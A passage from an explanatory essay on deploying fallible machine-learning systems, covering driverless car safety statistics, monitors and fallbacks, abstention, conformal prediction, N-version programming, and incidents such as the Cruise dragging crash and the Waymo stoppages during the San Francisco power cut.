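| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

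Early release makes the cars nearly perfect only five years sooner here. Much of the difference must come from adoption, because with early release far more people already have the cars by the time the cars become very safe.

Later evidence has weakened the assumption about learning. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reported on a study by Waymo's own staff, which found that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers on the same streets. Americans drive more than 50,000 times that distance in a year. So Waymo got most of the way to RAND's strictest standard without wide deployment, at least for injuries and in cities it had chosen. This does not undermine the argument from adoption, which does not depend on how the cars learn.

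### The cost of delay in a small example

If human drivers would cause $D$ deaths a year, driverless cars cover a share $a_t$ of the miles in year $t$, and they are safer by a fraction $r_t$, the lives saved that year are

$$D\times a_t\times r_t.$$

Suppose a country has 10,000 road deaths a year. Driverless cars are 10% safer than human drivers for the first ten years and 90% safer after that. Releasing them early does not speed up this improvement. Once they are on sale, their share of all driving rises by two percentage points a year, and a software update makes older cars as safe as new ones.

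| Policy | Lives saved, years 1–10 | Lives saved, years 11–30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1,100 | 73,800 | 74,900 |
| Release after ten years | 0 | 37,800 | 37,800 |
| Release now, ban after five years, start again in year 21 | 300 | 9,900 | 10,200 |

Waiting leads to 37,100 more deaths, and the early, mediocre cars would have prevented only 1,100 of them. The other 36,000 occur because adoption starts later. If adoption of the better cars had caught up immediately in year 11, waiting would have led to only the 1,100 deaths.

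The last row shows how the policy could backfire. If an early crash leads to a ban that lasts until year 21, early release saves about a quarter as many lives as waiting would have. Kalra worried about exactly this, and said a backlash could produce the greatest loss of life of all. Her own answer was "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband had co-founded a driverless vehicle company, Nuro, which RAND disclosed, adding that he had no influence on the work.)

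Judging systems by total harm also has an awkward consequence. It favours releasing cars that are 10% more dangerous than people for the first ten years, if they would cause 1,100 extra deaths and then prevent 73,800. A supporter who finds that unacceptable must also hold that nobody should face a higher risk today for the sake of people later on. Comparing harm at the moment of release respects that principle on average, but comparing it over decades may not.

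### Doctors and the drug-trial argument

Doctors are the most prominent recent advocates of this view. In late 2025, Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon in Pennsylvania, argued in *The New York Times* that driverless cars are a public health breakthrough. More than 100 Americans die on the roads each day. "If this was a disease, we would have declared war," he said in an interview on New Hampshire Public Radio (2025).

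In 2026 he and the cardiologist Eric Topol organised Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America’s Road Deaths* with 18 other clinicians, including a former US Surgeon General. They want states such as New York and Massachusetts to drop barriers that the evidence does not justify. They also want every operator to report crashes and miles driven, and independent auditors to check the figures against police reports, insurance claims and medical records. So far only Waymo publishes enough to judge, and the signatories accept that its results may not carry over to other companies. The University of Toronto's *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?* reports that researchers at the university and Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre, after analysing Waymo and federal data, also see great potential to prevent injuries, given proper oversight.

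Slotkin compares the situation to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. Schneier contrasted this with the opposite comparison by an author of the book *Driving Intelligence*, who thinks regulators would have halted any drug trial with so many deaths. A commenter called Gorgasal correctly replied that people die in many trials, and that the reason to stop one is that more people are dying with the treatment than without it.

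But nobody assigns car journeys at random, as a clinical trial assigns patients. Waymo chooses where it drives, and the human crash rate on those streets is an estimate. Schneier also thought Slotkin's article read as if Waymo had paid for it. Slotkin told Axios that neither he nor Topol is paid for their advocacy or has a financial interest in any driverless car company.

The urgency also depends on scale. In March 2026, when its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, Waymo (2026) estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash about every eight days. By that estimate, suspending a fleet that size for a year would lead to about 46 more such crashes. RAND reached its estimate of hundreds of thousands of lives saved by assuming that driverless cars will eventually do most of America's driving.

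### Which human driver

The national crash rate includes crashes by drunk drivers, so matching it is a low bar for an automated vehicle. In *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2021) wrote that a machine that only matches this rate drives like someone "somewhere between drunk and sober". He calculated the crash rates of better drivers using a study that recorded over 3,500 people in their own cars over three years and 30 million miles.

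His "model" driver is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Such driving made up an estimated 18.7% of all driving but only 12.3% of crashes, so its crash rate is about two-thirds of the average (0.123/0.187).

| Kind of driving | Crashes per 100 million miles | Reduction a machine needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 2,020 | none |
| Sober | 2,010 | 0.5% |
| Cautious | 1,479 | 27% |
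| Attentive | 1,350 | 33% |
| Model driver | 1,347 | 33% |
| Child in the rear seat | 673 | 67% |

In this count, attention makes far more difference than sobriety. But the count includes low-speed bumps that cause no damage, so it is a poor guide to how much alcohol raises the risk of a fatal crash. And the figure for trips with a child may partly reflect when and where parents drive.

A car 10% safer than average would have about 1,820 crashes per 100 million miles, 35% more than an attentive driver. Whether RAND's most permissive policy passes therefore depends on the baseline. A car 75% safer than average would have 505, fewer than any group in the table. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, a margin large enough that the choice among these baselines would probably not change the answer.

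Someone who cares about total harm should compare the machine with whatever driving it displaces. For a ride home from a bar at 2 a.m., that may be a drunk driver. For an ordinary taxi ride, it is a professional who ought to be sober and rested. If the passenger would otherwise have stayed at home, any risk from the ride is added risk, which is one reason RAND's model includes whether the cars make people travel more. The comparison also depends on where the system will be used. The EU rules tie it to the conditions in which the system will operate, while the UN regulation leaves that out.

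### Who bears the harm

A lower total can hide a transfer of risk. If 80 people in cars and 20 on foot die in a city each year, and after a change 30 of each die, deaths have fallen by 40% while deaths on foot have risen by half. The obvious repair is to require that no group $g$ does worse than before,

$$R_g^{\text{machine}}\le R_g^{\text{human}}\quad\text{for every } g,$$

which is stricter than positive risk balance. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* notes that current regulation leaves it unclear how companies should deal with concerns beyond net accident figures.

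On the evidence so far, this trade is not occurring with Waymo's cars. The doctors' letter cites a 92% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians and an 85% reduction in those involving cyclists. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) describes an earlier survey in which pedestrians and cyclists had a better opinion of driverless cars than regular drivers did, perhaps because these groups had noticed the danger from human drivers.

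Even so, the people a machine kills will mostly not be the people who would have died without it. An attentive driver who switched to the 10%-safer car would take on more risk. She could refuse to switch, but a pedestrian has no say in which cars are on the road. Professional drivers may also lose their jobs, a harm that crash statistics don't include. The doctors who signed the letter want governments to plan for those job losses now.

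### Strange failures and disasters nobody has seen

Driverless cars make mistakes that a competent person would not. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after three of the company's cars entered a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Judged purely by harm done, an odd failure counts for no more than an ordinary one with the same result. Nobody was hurt in these incidents, so they add nothing to the total.

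A near miss is evidence about future harm. A car that can't recognise a closed road may one day hit the people working on it. The equation for $R$ includes that crash, but the company's record to date does not. The true average already counts rare disasters, but nobody knows its value, and the measured average can miss them.

If a software fault or a cyberattack, which RAND named among the hazards, killed 100 people once every ten billion miles, that alone would be one death per 100 million miles, nearly the human rate. Yet a fleet that had driven 270 million miles, as Waymo's had by June 2026, would have a 97% chance of not having had such an event, so its record could look excellent until the first one.

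Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also worries that data from Waymo's past miles may not apply to its current cars. He told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, that the company keeps changing its software and vehicles.

Supporters can answer that waiting does not remove this uncertainty if the missing evidence can come only from driving, and that human drivers keep killing people at a known rate in the meantime. This is a good argument when the unseen disaster would be modest. When one fault could affect every car at once, the argument supports expanding in stages, with checks that don't rely on the crash record, rather than releasing the system everywhere as soon as the average looks better.

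### How much safer the public wants machines to be

Most people would not ride in a self-driving car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans how safe a self-driving or human-driven taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving one that was 10% safer than the average driver. One reason is that people think they drive very well. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as he or she did.

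In another experiment with 1,925 people, the researchers told half the participants about this common illusion. Those participants' ratings of their own driving fell from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they became less demanding of human taxi drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not measurably change. People's tendency to overrate their own driving is evidently not the whole explanation. Shariff and colleagues also point to betrayal aversion, a particular dislike of being hurt by something meant to protect. In older experiments, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. That choice nearly doubles the risk if the bad outcomes are equally bad.

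In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent showed people in China and South Korea a range of yearly death rates, from one in 1,000 to one in 10 million, and asked whether each was acceptable. Half the participants judged human-driven cars and half judged self-driving ones. The researchers compared the rates that equal shares of the two groups accepted and found that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. That means 75–80% fewer deaths, close to RAND's middle policy.

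However, people's survey answers differ from their behaviour. Half of the South Koreans said they would accept a yearly risk of one in 100,000 from human drivers, but the actual risk was more than eight times that, and they travelled by road anyway. Opinions of driverless cars also differ with experience. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that 71% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 would be uncomfortable riding in one. The TBD National Center at the University of Texas found that people who had already ridden in one were about three times as likely to feel comfortable riding alone. InsideEVs reported a poll in which 52% of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, against 34% elsewhere. Some of this difference is self-selection, since nervous people are less likely to book a robotaxi.

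Reimer thinks human drivers are a reasonable first benchmark, but that wider use requires much more: "If you're going to expand, it's gotta be magnitudes safer." Taken literally, one order of magnitude means a crash rate 90% lower, and two mean 99% lower. One reason to expect such a demand is that each crash may make the news, and a fleet that grows tenfold has to cut its crash rate by 90% to keep the number of crashes steady.

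Someone who counts only total harm would reply, correctly, that the larger fleet also prevents ten times as many human crashes, though nobody reports on those. But public anger can shut a fleet down, as in the last row of the delay example, and then the human crashes return. A regulator who wanted only to minimise deaths could therefore have good reason to demand more than "better than average", and to base the standard on how much a crash would delay adoption as well as how many people it would kill.

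## The case for building safe systems around fallible models

Many safety engineers build protections around a fallible model rather than give it sole control because its average performance is good, or wait for a near-perfect one. The National Academies committee wrote that machine-learned perception "will never be perfect, and system design must take this into consideration".

Suppose a model gives a dangerous output at an average rate of $p$ per hour. A monitor misses a share $m$ of these outputs. When it catches one, it switches to a fallback, which fails with probability $f$. The accident rate per hour is then

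$$p\,\big[m+(1-m)f\big].$$

If a model gives one dangerous output in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses 1% of dangerous outputs, and the fallback fails once in 1,000 uses, the system has an accident about once in 91,000 hours, which makes it about 91 times safer than the model alone. About nine in ten of the remaining accidents come from outputs that the monitor missed, so a better fallback would hardly help.

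Engineers also work backwards from a safety target for the whole system to a limit for each part. They draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and traces the combinations of failures that could cause it. If an accident requires several independent failures at once, their probabilities are multiplied to get the probability of the accident. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, used fault trees to derive limits on a classifier's error rate, and tried the method on underwater and ground robots. With the protections above, a target of one accident in ten million hours would allow the model one dangerous output in about 110,000 hours. As with the paired valves, this calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently.

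### Declining to answer

The cheapest protection is abstention, which means declining to answer or act when the system is not confident enough. A program that reads X-rays might answer the easy ones and send the rest to a radiologist. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective error is the error rate among those answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines both in general form. For a model $h$ that answers only when its confidence $c(X)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, they are

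$$\phi(\tau)=\Pr[c(X)\ge\tau],\qquad R(\tau)=\Pr[h(X)\neq Y \mid c(X)\ge\tau].$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 X-rays, on which the program would make 70 mistakes if it answered every one.

| Confidence needed to answer | X-rays answered | Wrong answers | Selective error | Sent to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 70 | 7.0% | 0 |
| 80% | 900 | 30 | 3.3% | 100 |
| 95% | 700 | 6 | 0.9% | 300 |
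| 99% | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 500 |

The strictest threshold cuts the error rate by a factor of 35, or about one and a half nines, without any change to the model. But the hospital needs a radiologist to read half the images.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose the threshold. The hospital can cap the selective error and have the model answer as many X-rays as the cap allows. Or, if its radiologists have time for only 300, it can fix coverage at 70% and minimize the selective error. For the second method, developers usually set the threshold using confidence scores on held-back data, as *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) explains. To answer 70% of cases, they choose the score that 30% of the held-back cases fall below.

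A third way is to compare costs. If a radiologist's reading costs $40 and is always right, and a wrong answer from the program does $20,000 of harm, the program should answer only when its chance of error is below 40/20,000, or 0.2%. This rule requires an accurate confidence score for each image.

In an idealised setting, a system that can abstain avoids all errors by keeping every candidate rule that fits its training data and answering only when they all agree. *Knowing When to Quit*, a 2026 paper on abstention in language models, credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with proving in 2010 that the coverage of such a system approaches 100% as data accumulate. The proof assumes noise-free data and a finite list of candidate rules. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method for neural networks gives a weaker guarantee. It uses labelled cases to choose a threshold that will, with high probability, keep the selective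 error below a chosen target.

That guarantee holds only for cases like those in the sample. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner that produces 5% of its images. The program assigns all of them confidence above 99% and is wrong on 30%. Of every 1,000 images, it now answers 475 familiar ones with about one mistake, and 50 unfamiliar ones with 15 mistakes. Its selective error is about 3%, fifteen times the guaranteed rate in the table. A stricter threshold could raise the error further, because it would remove familiar images first.

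This kind of overconfidence arises because most classifiers divide 100% of their probability among the classes they were trained on. An image of something else is still scored against those classes, and one of them may get a high probability. A separate novelty detector can help, but the National Academies committee explains that it will miss things too, because a network learns only the features it needed for its training task. If a new kind of object differs from the old ones in some other feature, the network represents it as something familiar. Engineers can test the detector on novelties they have thought of, but they can't check beforehand that these resemble the ones that will occur in use.

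Abstention is also harder in a moving car, which can't wait for a person to review the scene. The committee suggests acting cautiously instead. If the vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down as it approaches, since the object may be recognisable from closer up. If the object is unfamiliar and looks able to move, the car should keep well away from it.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

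Conformal prediction is a way to get a guaranteed error rate out of almost any model, including one whose confidence scores are poor. Instead of one answer, it gives a set of answers, which tends to be small for easy cases and large for hard ones. The developer starts with $n$ held-back cases and gives each a score $s$ that is high when the model found the correct answer unlikely, for example one minus the probability it assigned. To allow an error rate of $\alpha$, the developer sorts the scores and takes the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Call it $q$. For a new input, the set contains every answer that scores no more than $q$:

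$$C(x)=\{y : s(x,y)\le q\},\qquad \Pr\big[Y\in C(X)\big]\ge 1-\alpha.$$

With 999 held-back cases and a permitted error rate of 1%, $q$ is the 990th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 99% chance of falling in the first 990, regardless of how the model works.

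But the 99% is an average over all cases. Program B, the message sorter that misdirected every report of chest pain, could meet it even if the set left out the correct department for every such message. The guarantee also fails if conditions change, because a case from the new scanner is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Some methods adjust to gradual change, but they need the correct answers first, so they help little with the first disaster of its kind.

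People who use the sets to decide when to abstain can also misread the guaranteed error rate. Suppose the program acts only when the set contains a single answer, which happens in 500 of 1,000 cases. The guarantee permits ten misses in the 1,000, and all ten could be among the 500 cases it acts on, making its selective error 2%. *Knowing When to Quit* notes that newer conformal methods control selective accuracy directly.

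Conformal prediction also needs a lot of data to achieve high reliability. If the permitted error rate is 0.1% and there are fewer than 999 held-back cases, it must include every possible answer in every set. For an error rate of one in a billion, it would need 999,999,999 cases to rule out any answer. The method is therefore useful for deciding which ordinary cases a person should check, but it can't certify a system to aviation's standard.

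### Separately written programs

If a component fails once in 1,000 uses and a backup independently fails at the same rate, both fail once in a million uses. In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed applying this kind of redundancy to software. Separate teams would write the same program from one specification, and the system would run all the versions and use the majority answer. If three versions fail independently, each with probability $p$, at least two fail together with probability $3p^2-2p^3$, or about three in a million when $p$ is one in 1,000.

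Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

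If the programs had failed independently, two or more should have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases because of rounding. The student with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as the others.

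Nobody had copied. The likeliest explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input $x$, and let $p$ be its average over all inputs. Two separately written versions both fail with probability

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2]=p^2+\mathrm{Var}[\theta(X)].$$

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard. Each version fails on a tenth of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each version then fails once in 1,000 uses, as before. But both fail on the same input once in 10,000 uses, 100 times as often as if their failures were independent. The joint failure rate would be one in a million only if every input were equally hard.

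Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds that some of the critics had misdescribed it. Knight and Leveson had concluded that the usual calculation overstates the benefit of multiple versions, not that multiple versions are useless.

A rerun with AI coding agents supports both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on the next million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Among the 13 programs in Pascal, this happened on 419 tests, compared with an expected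 3 or so.

Most of the failures came from one geometry error. The programs had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Changing the programming language or the company behind the agent did not eliminate the problem. In 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

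Voting still reduced failures. Single programs averaged 387 failures per million tests, and groups of three averaged 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times per million tests, and the worst group failed 419 times. The improvement was worthwhile for an inexpensive precaution, but if the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure per million tests.

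Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models agreed more often when they came from the same developer, and also when they were individually more accurate. As models improve, a second model may therefore become a worse check on the first, which is a problem for companies that use one model to grade another.

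Testing cannot easily show that two components are independent enough. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need. Hardware engineers therefore look for shared causes of failure and design them out. A car might detect obstacles with both a camera and a radar, because glare that blinds the camera does not affect the radar. Engineers can still miss a shared cause. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed when one vibration damaged all three parts of a triple-redundant system.

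Two versions can also be useful without a vote. The Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed, because the crew could land safely without it. A Swedish railway system turned the signals red when its two versions disagreed. With two versions that each fail once in 1,000 uses, disagreements would stop the system about once in 500 uses, so the operator must be able to tolerate frequent use of the fallback.

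### Safe stops and the Cruise crash

The fallback should be simple enough for engineers to verify, which a large neural network is not. For a train, it can be a red signal. For a robotaxi, it is usually a stable stop, ideally out of traffic, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that this term overstates how safe the stop must be, since the engineering document that defines it requires only a stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

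On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked too late, struck her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. If it had stayed there, the fallback would have worked. But a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, and it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

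Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the car would either pull out of traffic or stay still, depending on what it had hit, where, and how hard. The software wrongly classified this crash as a side impact, so the car started to pull over. The software had lost track of the pedestrian before the collision and never identified her legs, although a side camera showed them throughout. The car stopped again only because her body was making a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

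The investigators Cruise hired found no broken hardware or software malfunction. The fallback depended on the same perception system that had just failed, so both failed together, much like two programs whose programmers misunderstood the same point of geometry. A simpler rule, to stay still after any collision until a person has looked, would have prevented the dragging even if the car didn't know where the pedestrian was. Remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

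Cruise staff described the sequence of events as an "insane hypothetical". The company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in March 2026, would cover that distance in two and a half weeks to six months. Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless systems and changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay still.

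Stopping can also cause harm. Stopped robotaxis had blocked San Francisco's streets several times that year, and Koopman suspects that the criticism pushed Cruise towards a design that cleared the road quickly. A car that stops on a motorway is in danger, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. Where no single action is always safe, the fallback has to choose between actions, which requires some of the perception that engineers hoped to avoid relying on.

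The people around the car were part of the system too, and they also failed. Cruise's remote contractors saw the dragging almost at once, but the managers handling the crisis learned of it only from a message at 3:45 the next morning. The company's first reports to federal regulators omitted the dragging, and Cruise later admitted to filing a false report, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

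### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Koopman thinks a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging, and perhaps the first impact. He is probably right in this case, since even Cruise's investigators accepted that an attentive driver would not have driven on. But people are bad at paying attention to a machine when they almost never have to intervene.

In 1993, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do two flight-simulator tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. The volunteers overlooked far more of the system's misses when its reliability was constant than when it varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all of the misses, so the problem seems to be how people divide their attention once they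 trust the machine. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone.

Making a machine more reliable may not make the machine and its human supervisor safer together. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake per 10,000 miles and an alert supervisor catches 95% of them, leaving one accident per 200,000 miles. Engineers then make the car ten times as reliable, but the supervisor, who now has almost nothing to do, catches only half of its mistakes. The accident rate is still one per 200,000 miles. The figures are invented, but they show why a company can't assume that a supervisor will perform as well with a later version as with an early one.

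Remote assistance avoids the problem of vigilance, because staff respond when a car requests help instead of watching it all day, so one person can serve many cars. But the Cruise car did not wait for help, and even when cars do, the staff must be able to keep up with the requests.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the outage stranded Waymo's cars. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual number, replies slowed, and cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

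Waymo (2026) reported to the state's utilities commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to move it. Ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, so the count overstates the effect of the dark signals.

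A small model shows how a team that copes easily on most days can fall hours behind. Suppose $N$ cars each drive for $Z$ minutes between requests, each request takes $s$ minutes of somebody's time, and $k$ people are on duty. Once all of them are busy, the average wait for a reply settles at about

$$\frac{N s}{k}-Z.$$

With 800 cars, ten staff and one minute per request, the first term is 80 minutes. On a normal day, when each car makes a request every two hours, the result is negative, so no lasting queue forms. If dark traffic signals make each car send a request after every five minutes of driving, the average wait is 75 minutes. Waymo has not published its real numbers. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that at a city hearing in March 2026 Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars.

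The city described the consequences in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. The city acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout. There had been a smaller warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during an emergency and got no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

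Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the robotaxi stoppages during the power cut looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car did what a cautious designer would want, stopping and asking for help when it was unsure. But the power cut caused the uncertainty, the stops and the surge in requests all at once, so the layers of protection were not independent. Some robotaxis also blocked others, as Stanford CIS noted, which is hard to sort out if remote staff deal with each car separately. Stopping protected the passengers but shifted some of the risk to whoever was waiting for the ambulance.

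Waymo has since added alerts for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. In the model this lengthens $Z$, and it should work well for the next power cut. San Francisco has asked regulators to go further and require emergency plans that grow with the size of each fleet, and exercises to test them, because the next disaster may be an earthquake that also takes down the communications network and leaves remote staff unable to reach the cars.

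## Why lower average error can leave rare failures in place

As a model's average performance improves, its rare failures sometimes fade and sometimes barely decrease, depending largely on why the model fails on those inputs. People who would deploy a machine once it does less harm than a person can hope that the rare failures will fade, while those who want near-perfect reliability first expect some to remain despite ordinary progress.

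### One-in-a-million events in the training loss

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, its parameters, in whatever direction lowers the average loss on the training examples. If a rare event makes up a share $q$ of those examples, the average loss is

$$(1-q)\,\ell_{\text{common}}+q\,\ell_{\text{rare}}.$$

Suppose the loss on common inputs is 0.1 and the loss on a rare event is 10. On the usual logarithmic scale, a loss of 10 means the model gave the right answer a probability of about one in 22,000. If the event occurs once in a million examples, it adds 0.00001 to the average loss. Eliminating that error would lower the average only as much as reducing the loss on common inputs by 0.01%.

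A test is also unlikely to reveal a failure on an event that occurs about once in a million cases. A 10,000-item test has a 1% chance of containing the event. If it does, the mistake lowers the model's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, while the score of a 97%-accurate model typically varies by about 0.17 points depending on which test items are chosen.

Rare examples still affect training, and they make up more of the remaining loss as the loss on common inputs shrinks. Once the common loss falls to 0.00001, the event in this example accounts for half the total. Large networks often reach that point because they have enough parameters to fit every training example, including the unusual ones. But a network can memorise its only photograph of an overturned lorry and still fail to recognise another overturned lorry. A training set of a million examples also has a 37% chance of not containing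 a one-in-a-million event at all.

### How slowly more data cover the unseen

More data would obviously help, but when rare situations come in many kinds, it helps slowly. Rank the kinds of situation from most to least common, and suppose that the $k$-th has probability

$$p_k=C\,k^{-a},\qquad a>1,$$

where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a power law, and a smaller exponent $a$ means a heavier tail. After $n$ random examples, the chance that kind $k$ has not yet appeared is $(1-p_k)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np_k}$. The expected share of future situations that belong to a kind never seen is therefore

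$$U(n)=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^n\approx\sum_k p_k\,e^{-np_k}.$$

The exponential is close to 0 for kinds much more common than one in $n$, and close to 1 for kinds much rarer than that. So the unseen kinds are roughly those with $p_k<1/n$. Setting $C k^{-a}=1/n$ puts the cut-off at rank $K=(Cn)^{1/a}$, and adding up everything beyond it gives

$$U(n)\approx\int_K^\infty C\,k^{-a}\,dk=\frac{C\,K^{1-a}}{a-1}\;\propto\;n^{-(1-1/a)}.$$

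For $a=2$ the unseen share falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. (A more careful evaluation of the sum gives about $0.69/\sqrt{n}$.)

| Training examples | Share of new situations of a kind never seen, $a=2$ |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.69% |
| 1 million | 0.069% |
| 100 million | 0.0069% |

When $a=2$, each tenfold cut in the share of situations not yet covered takes 100 times as much data, so going from 99% coverage to 99.9999999% takes $10^{14}$ times as much. In general, a tenfold cut takes $10^{a/(a-1)}$ times as much data, which is about 32 times for $a=3$, 1,000 times for $a=1.5$ and a million times for $a=1.2$. Finding one particular failure that is ten times rarer takes only ten times as many miles, but covering the tail takes more because the rarer kinds of failure are also more numerous.

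The calculation assumes that a model fails on every unseen kind and succeeds on every kind it has seen. Real models generalise. If a model handles a share $g$ of unseen kinds correctly, its failure rate is $(1-g)\,U(n)$, so a fixed $g$ of 90% buys one nine, once, and the next nine still takes 100 times the data. To escape the curve, $g$ itself has to rise as models get better. People who expect larger models to solve the problem are in effect betting that it will. The exponent is also hard to estimate, since it mostly describes events that nobody has recorded yet. (A related count, of facts that appear only once in the training text, underlies a lower bound on how often some language models hallucinate.)

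Developers can also stage rare situations, simulate them or search a fleet's recordings for them instead of taking examples at random. The National Academies committee wants public data sets built this way, with the task divided into scenarios and each scenario assigned a severity of harm. The aim would be to keep risk below a limit however often each scenario occurs. Such data sets would help with scenarios that somebody has thought to include.

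### Shortcuts that work on most inputs

A model can also fail on inputs made up entirely of features it has seen thousands of times, because it learned the wrong rule. Suppose 95% of the birds in a set of photographs are in their usual habitat. A rule that identifies birds only from the background will be right 95% of the time. Identifying them from their own features, with 90% accuracy in any habitat, gives a lower average. Training that rewards average accuracy therefore favours the background rule, even though that rule is wrong about every bird outside its usual habitat.

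Researchers call a rule like this a shortcut. In 2018, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found one in a program they had trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The training images came from two hospital systems, one where 34% of the images showed pneumonia and one where about 1% did. A network could tell almost perfectly which system an image came from, and the system alone was a good guide to the diagnosis. On new images from the same two systems, the program ranked a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it 93% of the time. On images from a third system, the figure was about 82%.

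If developers can guess the shortcut, they can change the training data so that the shortcut no longer works. But for safety-critical systems, the National Academies committee wants a guarantee that every relationship the model has learned is causal. Methods for learning causes often need controlled interventions in the training data, which may be hard to arrange. Other tools show which part of an image or which training examples led to an output. The committee compares these tools to software debuggers, which are useful but labour-intensive.

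### The Waterbirds experiment

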